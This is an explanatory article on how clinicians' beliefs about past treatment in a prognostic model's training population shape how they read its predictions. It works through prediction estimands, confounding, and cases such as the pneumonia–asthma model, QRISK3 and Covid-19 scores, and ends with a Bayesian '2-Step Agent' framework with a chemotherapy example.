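# How clinicians' assumptions about a model's training population affect decisions with AI support

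## What a clinical prediction says about a patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and stage of disease, to estimate the patient's present or future health. Clinicians use these estimates when deciding whether to order further tests, monitor a disease or start a treatment. Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic and hip fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, according to the reporting guideline *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Every model is based on records of past patients, whose outcomes depended partly on how their doctors treated them, so a clinician who is wrong about that treatment can misread a correct estimate.

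The same prediction can support opposite treatments, depending on how the clinician believes the patients in the training data were treated. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. The patient comes from the same population as the people whose records were used to train the model. If the clinician believes that those people received minimal treatment, two months is roughly how long patients live with little treatment, and a very heavy treatment may extend this patient's life. If the clinician believes that they received the heaviest treatment, two months is how long patients live even with it. Palliative care, which aims at comfort, is then the better choice because it spares the patient unnecessary suffering.

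Oncologists already receive predictions of death in practice, and a programme built on these predictions can change treatment. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at nine cancer clinics with 20,506 patients. An algorithm flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months, and the researchers sent clinicians lists of these patients and reminder texts on the morning of the visit. Conversations about the patient's priorities rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of visits with flagged patients. Among all patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The researchers tested the predictions and reminders together, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the predictions. Its outcomes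 also did not include how clinicians interpreted them.

### From records to a prediction

A prognostic model predicts a future outcome, such as survival, which treatment can still change. Its training population is the past patients whose records the developers used, together with the care those patients received. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) work through a typical example, a model for depressive symptoms in pregnancy. They took data on 5,372 pregnant women and chose 15 candidate predictors, including age, unemployment and any history of mental health problems. A fitting procedure found the weights that best reproduced the women's scores on a 30-point depression questionnaire, and shrank the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero, leaving nine. To predict a new patient's score, the program multiplies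 her values by the weights and adds up the results.

Some models use data from far larger groups. The developers of QRISK2, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, used records of more than 1.5 million patients from 355 British general practices (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*). However large the group, the output is an estimate of the average outcome among past patients with the same recorded characteristics. Statisticians write this as E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y given the characteristics X.

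Treatment does not appear in that expression. A treatment-naive model is a prognostic model that does not take the treatment as an input. For example, a program that predicts cancer survival from age, tumour stage and blood results, with no field for chemotherapy, is treatment-naive with respect to chemotherapy. The term is easy to misread because it describes the model's inputs, not the patients, many of whom may have had chemotherapy.

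Suppose that 100 past patients shared a new patient's age, stage and blood results, and that their doctors operated on 80 of them. Of those 80, 8 died within a year, or 10%. Of the other 20, who were just as ill to begin with, 8 died as well, or 40%. A treatment-naive model pools the two groups and returns 16%, which is neither the risk with surgery nor the risk without it. Had the doctors operated on only 20 of the 100, there would have been 2 deaths among those 20 and 32 among the rest, and the model would return 34% for an identical patient with an identical disease. In general, when the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike,

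predicted risk = p × (risk with treatment) + (1 − p) × (risk without treatment),

where p is the share of similar past patients who received the treatment. The way doctors gave the treatment to the training population is the past treatment policy, and van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the pooled figure a risk "under current care". It holds for a new patient only if doctors go on treating as they did before. A low figure may therefore reflect successful aggressive treatment of similar patients in the past, in which case holding back treatment would be a mistake.

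A prediction always describes patients under some form of care, whatever data it is based on. *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* states that methodologists regard all participants in a study as receiving some kind of treatment, even when that involves no active intervention. A full statement of what a prediction estimates, which statisticians call the prediction estimand, therefore has to include the assumed treatment.

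A clinician choosing a treatment needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference in the patient's expected outcome between two treatment options. In the surgical example, surgery lowers the risk from 40% to 10%, an effect of 30 percentage points. The clinician can't work this out from the model's prediction of 16%, because the model would have given the same prediction if patients' risk were 16% with or without surgery. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that models meant to guide treatment should supply predictions under intervention, which estimate the outcome if a stated treatment were given or withheld. Sometimes one such prediction is enough, because a patient whose risk without treatment is already very low may not need treatment, whatever its effect.

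High risk is also a poor guide to who will benefit. A frail patient whose risk of death falls from 60% to 58% with treatment gains less than a fitter one whose risk falls from 20% to 10%. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same distinction between predicting that a patient will do badly and predicting that the patient will do better on one treatment than on another.

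### Why diagnosis is different

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition at the time the clinician uses the model. ADNEX, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women who are due for surgery. The surgeon uses the estimate to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one, but this choice does not affect whether the tumour was malignant when the estimate was made.

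This makes the number easier to use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that guidance often sets the threshold for advanced surgery at a 10% probability of malignancy. A surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. The surgeon still has to know how much advanced surgery helps patients with cancer and harms those without it, but beliefs about how earlier surgeons operated do not change what the 10% means. Beliefs about earlier treatment do change what a prognostic model's prediction means, because that treatment helped produce the outcomes the model averages.

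### What the usual measures of accuracy cover

Researchers judge a model mainly by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between predictions and observed outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will go on to have the event. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. Researchers usually measure it with the c statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the event a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had a c statistic of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

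A model can have one property without the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking of the women, and hence the c statistic, unchanged, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. A model that gave all 894 women a probability of 49% would match the overall rate of cancer, but the surgeon couldn't use it to distinguish women at high risk from those at low risk.

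Both properties can change when a model is used at another hospital, because the case mix changes. Case mix covers the patients' ages, their illnesses, how severe those illnesses are and how common the outcome is. Riley and colleagues also include the treatment patients received. For example, a specialist referral centre sees sicker patients than a regional hospital, so a model developed at the first may give invalid risks at the second. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats this problem as routine.

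Even perfect calibration leaves the treatment effect open. Nyberg and colleagues prove this with a small example in which higher outcomes are better. A patient's outcome is

Y = X + N × A + noise,

where X is a known characteristic, A is the dose and N is the effect of one unit of dose. Past doctors gave an average dose μ, regardless of X, so the average outcome of patients with characteristic x was x + N × μ. In one possible world N = 1 and μ = 1. In the other N = −1 and μ = −1 (a negative dose can stand for a dose below some reference level). The product is 1 in both, so the best treatment-naive model predicts x + 1 in both and is perfectly calibrated in both. Yet raising the dose by one unit improves the outcome by 1 in the first world and worsens it by 1 in the second. More records of X and Y would not help, because the two worlds generate the same distribution of them. The missing information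 is what past doctors did.

Good performance statistics are therefore weak grounds for using a prognostic model to guide treatment. Van Calster and colleagues make a separate argument that good calibration and discrimination do not establish that a model is useful for decisions, because neither measure accounts for the consequences of different errors. Clinical researchers nonetheless tend to treat prediction as an end in itself instead of a step towards choosing a treatment, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026).

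### How a prediction changes a belief

The clinician fills this gap in the prediction with what they already think. A prior belief is what a decision maker believes before seeing the prediction, and how firmly they believe it. For example, an oncologist might be fairly sure that a certain chemotherapy adds several months of life, and almost certain that most patients in the model's records received it. A mistaken belief, or "misaligned prior" in the technical literature, is a prior belief centred on a value that differs from the truth.

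Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. For each possibility, one multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and then compares the results. Suppose a clinician thinks there is an 80% chance that a heavy treatment works well and a 20% chance that it does little. The model predicts two months, and the clinician believes that its training population received the heavy treatment. The probability of such a short prediction is then perhaps 10% if the treatment works well and 60% if it does little. Out of 100 such situations, a short prediction would occur in 8 where the treatment works well (10% of 80) and in 12 where it does little (60% of 20). The clinician's confidence in the treatment should therefore fall to 8 out of 20, or 40%, and a treatment with severe side effects may no longer seem worth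 giving.

Now suppose a second clinician believes that the past patients had only minimal treatment. Since those patients never received the heavy treatment, their short survival is equally likely whether or not it works, and this clinician's confidence in it stays at 80%. Both clinicians reasoned correctly from their beliefs. But if the past patients did have minimal treatment, the first clinician lost confidence in the heavy treatment because of evidence that had no bearing on it. If that clinician then withholds a treatment that works, and that they would have given without the model, the result is harmful support, meaning decision support that leads to worse expected outcomes than the same person deciding without it.

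Real clinicians are seldom certain about how past patients were treated either. In a second scenario from Nyberg and colleagues, the clinician expects treated patients to survive 6 to 12 months, believes that the training population was treated, and then sees a prediction of two months. The clinician now has to revise at least one of these beliefs. Some of the past patients may have gone untreated, in which case treatment may still help this one, or the treatment may be weaker than the clinician thought. Nyberg and colleagues' formal model describes how a perfectly rational clinician would revise both beliefs.

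### Over-trust and inaccurate models

Much research on AI support concerns people who rely on a model too much or too little. A doctor who follows a risk score despite plain signs to the contrary at the bedside is relying on it too much, and more scepticism would help. In the thought experiment, two months may be the right average for patients like this one, and the clinician may give that forecast the right weight, but the clinician is wrong about the care that patients in the training data received. General scepticism would not be a good solution, because it would also lead clinicians with accurate beliefs about past care to discard good information.

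The mistake can also occur when the model is not faulty. Models do fail, often when they are used on a different mix of patients. The Wells score, a diagnostic model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), was developed in hospital outpatients, and 3% of those it placed in the low-risk group had a clot. Riley and colleagues report that the figure was 12% among patients in general practice, which is too high for a doctor to rule out a clot on the score alone. A model can also have the wrong mathematical form, such as a straight line where risk rises along a curve. A well-specified model has a form that can represent the true average outcome for each kind of patient.

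An audit can catch errors like the Wells score's by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes. The two-month prediction would pass the same audit if similar patients, given the same care as before, lived for two months on average. But the audit would not show what the clinician believed that care was.

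## How past treatment shapes a prediction and how it is misread

Consider two groups of patients with the same disease. In group A, 40% of patients die within a year without treatment and 10% die with it. In group B, 20% die without treatment and 15% die with it. Past doctors treated 90% of the patients in group A but only 10% of those in group B. Assume that they chose whom to treat at random within each group, so that treated and untreated patients in the same group were otherwise alike. A treatment-naive model pools all the patients in a group and gives these risks:

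Group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Group B: 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 20% = 19.5%

Both figures are correct as risks under current care. Group A has the lower predicted risk, but treatment lowers its risk by 30 percentage points and group B's by only 5. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in each group. Under current care, it would treat 90 patients in group A and 10 in group B, and expect 32.5 deaths. If it instead gave all 100 treatments to group B because of its higher predicted risk, it should expect 55 deaths, 15 in group B and 40 in group A. If it gave them all to group A, it should expect 30.

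How badly a clinician misreads the 13% prediction depends on what share of past patients they believe were treated. Suppose a clinician knows that patients in group A have a 10% risk with treatment and wants to work out their risk without it. If the clinician correctly believes that 90% of past patients were treated, they will calculate an untreated risk of 40%. If they believe the share was 80%, they will get 25%, and if they believe it was half, they will get 16%. A clinician who assumes that nobody was treated will take 13% as the untreated risk and see little reason to treat.

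The sums are this simple only because treatment was random within each group, as a randomised trial ensures by design. Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *When and how to use data from randomised trials*, explain that developers can use trial data to estimate the risk without a treatment by fitting a model to the control group alone. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, and most models are built from everyday records, in which doctors chose whom to treat. If doctors had picked the sickest members of group A for treatment, the death rate among treated patients would have reflected how ill they were as well as the treatment's effect.

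### Four kinds of predicted risk

In the example, doctors gave or withheld the treatment at the start. In practice, treatment often begins months or years after the prediction, so developers have to decide how to count patients who start it during follow-up. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines four prediction estimands that result from this decision and illustrates them with Dutch patients starting dialysis for kidney failure. The outcome was death within ten years and the treatment was a kidney transplant. In the table below, T is the time until death, V is the time until a transplant and t is ten years. Every probability is for patients with the same recorded characteristics, and the last column gives the result for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

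| Prediction estimand | What it estimates | Formula | Risk at age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death within ten years, with or without a transplant | P(T ≤ t) | 43% |
| Composite outcome | Death or a transplant within ten years, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ t) | 95% |
| While untreated | Death within ten years and before any transplant | P(T ≤ t and T < V) | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death within ten years if nobody received a transplant | P(T ≤ t) with V set to infinity | 59–62% |

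The researchers had data on 2,045 patients, of whom 749 received a transplant and 1,470 died. Their model used only age and type of dialysis, and they intended it as an illustration, not for use in clinics. The range in the last row comes from four methods of estimating the same quantity.

A doctor who takes 43% as the risk for a patient who stays on dialysis understates that risk by 16 to 19 percentage points, and so undervalues a transplant. Van Geloven and colleagues warned in 2020 that the same confusion over statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) could lead doctors to undertreat patients. The reverse mistake is to give the hypothetical figure of about 60% to a patient who may well get a transplant, which makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Similarly, in liver transplant research, dropping patients from the analysis at transplantation produced estimates of waiting-list mortality that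 were higher than the mortality observed.

The while-untreated figure of 34% is low partly because many patients receive a transplant before they can die waiting for one. A doctor who reads it as the risk of death without a transplant may underestimate that risk and conclude that the patient can safely wait. A doctor who reads it as the total risk of death leaves out deaths after transplantation, of which there were 248 in the Dutch data.

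The composite figure would be the most alarming to misread, because 95% looks like near-certain death when much of it is the chance of a transplant. It also hides differences between patients. A 50-year-old and a 70-year-old had very similar composite risks, because the younger patient was less likely to die but more likely to receive a transplant. Someone who used the composite risk to judge how ill patients were would think the two equally ill.

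Of the four, only the hypothetical risk still applies when doctors change whom they treat. The other three can become wrong when doctors use them to decide on that treatment, a problem known as the prediction paradox. But the hypothetical risk is the hardest to estimate, because nobody observes how the transplanted patients would have fared without a transplant. Developers have to infer this from other patients, which requires, among other things, records of the factors that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

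Users often cannot tell which kind of risk a published model predicts. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. For five models, the analysis dropped patients at transplantation, which amounts to trying to estimate the hypothetical risk, but none of the five papers explained what this meant for the predictions. Three analyses counted deaths after transplantation, and three excluded everyone who later received a transplant. The papers on the other five models did not report how transplants were handled, so a doctor using one of those models cannot know whether a predicted risk of 40% includes the benefit of transplantation.

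### Models that ignore treatment

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven and colleagues) describes three common ways of handling treatment when developing a model: ignoring it, restricting the data to patients who did or did not receive it, or including it as an input. When a model ignores treatment, the typical mistake is to conclude that a patient at low predicted risk needs little care.

A project in the mid-1990s came close to acting on this mistake. It aimed to reduce hospital admissions for pneumonia by predicting each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the programs under test produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern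 was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The project team noticed the problem before any clinical trial. Neural networks had given the most accurate predictions, but nobody could inspect how they worked, and the team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The team worried more about similar patterns it had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low risk and doctors might send them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read and change. The case shows that a dangerous misreading was possible, but there is no record of a doctor sending an asthma patient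 home because of the model.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed removing the asthma term or changing it by hand so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

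Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object that changing the model's weight for asthma leaves the underlying problem in place. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, whereas its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Its developers stated in 1997 that they assumed the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients. Later writers missed this and blamed machine learning for finding a misleading pattern. The objection is strong because changing the weight corrects the prediction only for one group whose special treatment was easy to spot. The prediction for everyone else is still an estimate of risk with hospital care.

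In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) also treats the model's correctness as dependent on its use. Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer can use predictions of risk under current care without adjusting them, because it wants to know what will happen to patients if hospitals keep treating them as usual.

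QRISK3, a later version of the ten-year risk model QRISK2, raises the same problem. General practitioners in the United Kingdom use it when deciding whether to offer statins. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins at the start, but kept people who began taking them later and ignored those later prescriptions. Statisticians call these later starts "treatment drop-in". *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) points out that excluding existing users does not deal with them.

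In an invented example, people with certain characteristics have a ten-year risk of 12% without statins and 8% if they start them soon after the assessment. If 60% of them started, chosen at random, the model would predict a risk of 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 12% = 9.6%. A doctor who offers statins only at 10% or above would not offer them to a person whose untreated risk is 12%. The size of the real error depends on how many people in the QRISK3 data started statins and how much they benefited. If few started them, the prediction is close to the untreated risk. Van Geloven and colleagues use QRISK3 to show that doctors could make this mistake, but they do not report any patient who went without a statin because of it.

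Guidance on QRISK3 has changed since the model appeared in 2017, but only partly addresses this problem. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, revised its advice on risk assessment and statins in May 2023. Under NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), doctors should offer the statin atorvastatin to people with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more. They should not rule it out below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it or there is concern that the score is too low. The guideline lists groups whose risk the available tools may underestimate, including people who already take medicines for cardiovascular risk factors. That warning covers treatment at the time of the assessment, but the list does not mention statins that people in the training population started later.

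According to the trade magazine *Practice Nurse*, the model's developers published a newer version, QRISK4, in April 2024 and added predictors such as learning disabilities, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and many cancers. Adding predictors does not by itself change the assumptions about later treatment built into a model. NICE had not switched to QRISK4 by spring 2026, and its *Quality statement 1* still refers to QRISK3, or to QRISK2 at practices whose software does not yet include QRISK3.

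### Models based only on treated or untreated patients

A developer who wants to predict the risk without treatment might use only the records of untreated patients, and might use only those of treated patients to predict the risk with treatment. Each prediction applies to the kind of patient whom past doctors chose not to treat, or chose to treat. It is a mistake to assume that it applies to everyone for whom a doctor is now considering the treatment.

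EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery. Its developers used data only from patients who had surgery, but van Geloven and colleagues note that it has been suggested as an aid for deciding whether to operate. A frail patient might have a predicted risk of 5%. Past patients with the same recorded characteristics had all seemed fit enough for surgery, and their surgeons may have judged this partly from impressions they didn't record. If those surgeons would have turned the frail patient away, the patient's risk could be well above 5%. The score also doesn't estimate the patient's risk without surgery, which the surgeon needs for comparison.

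The same limitation affects research on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a heart-lung machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood outside the body. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a systematic review of 58 studies of models that predict how ECMO patients will fare. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, but in 11 the stated primary aim was to inform the decision to start it. If such a model predicts a 60% risk of death, a doctor might conclude that ECMO is not worth starting, although the patient's risk without it could be 90%.

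If a model based on treated patients predicts a very poor outcome even with treatment, a doctor and patient may reasonably decide against it without knowing the exact risk of going untreated. But the prediction must be valid for patients whom doctors have not yet selected for treatment. The preprint of the article by van Geloven and colleagues gives another example from organ transplantation, where researchers have suggested using models based only on transplant recipients to decide who should join the waiting list. In these examples, developers and other researchers recommended models for decisions that the data could not support, but the examples do not show how often doctors followed the recommendations.

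Using only untreated patients works best with historical data from before the treatment existed, when doctors could not have selected anyone for it. Such data are rare, however, and other aspects of care may have changed since. With more recent data, developers can introduce another error by keeping only people who never started the treatment during follow-up. A patient who lives for ten years has more chances to start the treatment, and is therefore more likely to be excluded, than one who dies in the second month. The remaining group contains too many early deaths, so the model overstates the risk without treatment. Epidemiologists call this type of error immortal time bias.

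### Models that include treatment as an input

If a model has a yes-or-no field for treatment, clinicians can enter "yes", then "no", and compare the two predicted risks to help decide whether to treat. When the model is built from ordinary records, this compares people who happened to receive the treatment with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in ways that the model does not include. Lin and colleagues conclude that changing the entry in this way will rarely, if ever, give the correct risks.

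PREDICT, a set of equations from New Zealand, shows how misleading the comparison can be. The equations estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and were developed from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people. Van Geloven and colleagues applied them to a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5. Her predicted risk is 15%, but it falls to 11% if the user changes only the entry for blood pressure drugs. For a woman with a lower cholesterol ratio, the preprint gives a risk of 11% with the drugs and 8% without them. A reader who took these figures at face value would conclude that both women should stop taking their medication.

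The likely explanation is confounding, in which another factor affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. People usually take blood pressure drugs because a doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure, and the underlying condition raises their risk of heart disease. PREDICT accounts for the woman's current blood pressure but not an earlier diagnosis. When the user changes the entry to "no", the equations give the risk of people who never needed the drugs.

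Confounding can make a beneficial drug look harmful. Suppose 1,000 people are identical on every characteristic in a model, but half have an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. The drug lowers risk from 20% to 15% in people with the diagnosis and from 8% to 6% in those without it, a reduction of a quarter in both groups. Doctors prescribe it to 400 of the 500 people with the diagnosis and to 100 of the 500 without it.

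| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People with the diagnosis | 400 people, 60 events | 100 people, 20 events |
| People without the diagnosis | 100 people, 6 events | 400 people, 32 events |
| Risk that the model reports | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| Average risk if all 1,000 did the same | 10.5% | 14% |

A clinician who compared the model's two predictions would conclude that the drug raises the risk by almost 3 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 3.5. Each prediction is also a wrong estimate of what a person's risk would be if they took the drug or did not. Restricting the data to people who do not take the drug would not fix this, because it would again give 10.4% in the invented example and, as van Geloven and colleagues note, around 11% for the 75-year-old woman in PREDICT. They present the equations as a warning and cite no case of a doctor stopping a patient's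 medication because of them.

The choice of patients can also create a false comparison. Several models based on patients with heart conditions predicted a lower risk of death for those with obesity than for those without it. Obesity is a major cause of heart problems, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have developed their condition for another reason, such as a genetic one. If that other cause is more dangerous, obesity is a sign that a patient does not have it. A doctor might wrongly infer from the predictions that heart patients should gain weight, but gaining weight would not remove a patient's genetic risk.

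Another problem arises when a model adjusts for consequences of the treatment or habit being studied. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers analysed the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom. After adjusting for other factors, including respiratory diseases, they found that smokers had a lower risk of dying from Covid-19 than non-smokers. But smoking can cause respiratory disease, so comparing smokers and non-smokers who have the same lung disease leaves out some of the harm that smoking does.

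The researchers had warned against interpreting this result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking protected against death from Covid-19. As a result, France nearly excluded smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people. A written warning may therefore not be enough to prevent a causal misreading. The case is weaker evidence about clinicians, because the readers were policymakers and their mistake concerned the effect of smoking, not the care that past patients had received.

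### How developers handled treatment in Covid-19 models

In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) reviewed 33 papers, dated up to 5 May 2020, on models for predicting the course of Covid-19. Two researchers recorded how each model's developers intended doctors to use it and how they had handled treatments that began after the prediction, then judged whether that handling suited the intended use.

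Of the 33 papers, 21 (64%) recommended using their model to decide whether to start treatment but had not estimated a risk suited to that decision. Twelve of these did not mention later treatment, five mentioned it without accounting for it, and four counted it as part of the outcome. In another 7 papers (21%), it was unclear what kind of risk the model predicted. Only 5 papers (15%) had a clear match between the estimated risk and the model's intended use, and all 5 had set out to predict a composite outcome. None of the 33 used the hypothetical estimand, which Prosepe and colleagues recommend for decisions about starting treatment.

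The 64% is a rate of mismatches in published papers, not of mistakes by doctors, and it comes from the first months of an emergency, when researchers were working fast. Still, the same problem affected at least one model that became very widely used, the 4C mortality score for hospital patients with Covid-19. Its creators recommended it to support medical decisions. Two other researchers, Sperrin and McMillan, objected that it could give only the risk of death under the treatments in use when it was developed.

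When intensive care beds are scarce, counting treatment as part of the outcome can lead a hospital to partly repeat its earlier choices. A model that predicts "death or admission to intensive care" gives high risks to patients who are likely to die, but also to patients whom doctors already tended to admit, and both groups would get priority if beds went to those with the highest scores. Ignoring treatment can instead make a young patient with severe Covid-19 appear to be at low risk, because similar patients had received intensive care. That patient might then not get a bed.

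Prosepe and colleagues examined how much the choice of estimand affected predictions, using Dutch records of 22,251 hospital patients who had tested positive for COVID-19 in 2020. They predicted death within 28 days from age, sex, number of other medical conditions and wave of the pandemic, with admission to intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other conditions in the second wave, the predicted risk was 46% under the composite estimand, 40% when intensive care was ignored, 39% under the hypothetical estimand and 33% under the while-untreated estimand. The composite estimand also ranked patients differently. It put people under 70 at higher risk, and older people at relatively lower risk, than the other estimands did, because younger patients were very likely to enter intensive care but not to die.

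The hypothetical figure of 39% is almost certainly too low. It estimates the risk if nobody could enter intensive care, so it should be higher than the 40% risk under the care patients actually received. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the error mainly to unmeasured confounding. Their data lacked important signs of severe illness, such as breathing rate and oxygen saturation, so the model could not separate the effect of intensive care from the poor condition of the patients who needed it.

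## How a clinician can learn from a prediction

A clinician who knows how doctors treated past patients can sometimes infer a treatment's effect from a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient will live for 16 months, and the clinician knows what dose of a drug similar patients received and how long such patients live without it. The clinician can then attribute any additional months to the drug and divide them by the dose to get the drug's effect per unit.

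Nyberg and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical framework called the 2-Step Agent ("agent" is the usual decision-theory term for someone who makes a choice). In the first step, the clinician uses the prediction as evidence about the past patients to update their beliefs about past treatment and its effect. In the second step, the clinician uses the updated beliefs to estimate the treatment effect for the new patient and decides what to do. The framework makes it possible to calculate how much a particular belief would change a decision or a patient's outcome, which van Geloven and colleagues did not do when they argued earlier that models which ignore treatment can mislead clinicians.

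Nyberg and colleagues assume that the clinician in the framework reasons perfectly. They accept that this may not be realistic, but they wanted to study a best case, in which the model has no flaws and any bad decision must come from what the clinician believed beforehand. Their results therefore describe what a person could learn from a prediction, and are not evidence of what doctors do learn.

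### What the clinician knows

The clinician has read the model's documentation but never sees the training data. They know what type of model it is (a straight-line formula, for example) and how many patients were in the training data, but not the fitted weights. They also know which inputs the model uses, and that treatment is not one of them.

Clinicians do not know for certain how past doctors gave the treatment. Recent guidelines recommend that developers describe this to users. Nyberg and colleagues nonetheless modelled a clinician without that information, because this situation is common in practice and gives a baseline for comparison with better-informed users. Asking the developers would not always help, because "current care" is often poorly defined, as van Geloven and colleagues point out.

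The clinician starts with prior beliefs about four things:

- the characteristics of the past patients
- the way past doctors gave the treatment
- the variation in outcomes that has other causes
- the effect of the treatment

The effect is a single unknown number that is the same for every patient. A clinician must be uncertain about it to learn from a prediction, because no prediction could change the mind of a clinician who was already sure of its value.

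### The two steps

To update these beliefs, the clinician considers many possible combinations of them. For each combination, they imagine a set of past patients, fit the model to those patients and calculate what it would predict for the new patient. Combinations that give a result close to the actual prediction become more probable. This is Bayesian updating over a continuous range of possibilities. In this framework, the new patient is assumed to come from the same population as the past patients, so the new patient's characteristics also count as evidence. An unusually heavy patient, for instance, is a slight reason to think past patients were heavier than the clinician had supposed.

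The second step needs a separate calculation because the clinician, not the past treatment policy, now determines the treatment. Statisticians write do(A = a) for an intervention that sets treatment A to the value a. For a patient with characteristics x, the estimated benefit of option a₁ over option a₀ is

benefit = E[Y | x, do(A = a₁)] − E[Y | x, do(A = a₀)],

where Y is the outcome and higher values are better. The clinician averages this benefit over all the combinations of beliefs that remain plausible, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The decision rule is to choose a₁ if the average exceeds a threshold, τ.

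Tajik, Zafarmand and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions*, explain how to choose such a threshold. It is the smallest benefit that outweighs the treatment's harms and burdens not counted in the outcome measure. They set it at zero for a cervical pessary, a device intended to prevent early birth in women expecting twins or triplets, because the device costs €38 and has no serious side effects. A toxic cancer drug would need a higher threshold.

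*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a different problem, in which a rational decision maker chooses between their own answer and an AI system's by judging which is more likely to be right. This suits a program that recommends a diagnosis, but a survival prediction doesn't recommend anything. A clinician can accept the prediction completely and still have to work out what it implies about treatment.

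The perfectly rational user in Guo and colleagues' framework also knows the true probabilities, so seeing the AI's answer can never make their decisions worse on average. This guarantee does not hold for a clinician in the 2-Step Agent who starts from a mistaken belief. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes harm to people combining AI advice badly with what they already know. The clinician in the 2-Step Agent combines the two correctly, so any harm must have another cause.

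### A worked example with chemotherapy

Nyberg and colleagues apply the framework to a highly simplified case of chemotherapy. Survival in months depends on the patient's weight and on the dose:

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose + chance variation

past dose = 0.125 × weight + extra dose

Each unit of dose adds one month of survival. Past patients weighed 80 on average. The treatment protocol set the dose at an eighth of a patient's weight, but doctors gave 2 units more on average. A past patient who weighed 80 therefore received 10 + 2 = 12 units on average and lived for 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. The model is a straight line fitted to the weights and survival times of 1,000 past patients, and it predicts about 16 months for a new patient who weighs 80.

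The fitted line would mislead anyone who read it as the effect of weight. At a fixed dose, each extra unit of weight shortens survival by 0.1 months. But doctors also gave past patients 0.125 more units of chemotherapy for each extra unit of weight, which lengthened survival by 0.125 months. The model therefore predicts slightly longer survival for heavier patients, 16.5 months at a weight of 100 and 15.5 at a weight of 60. For the same reason, the asthma patients in the pneumonia data appeared to be at low risk.

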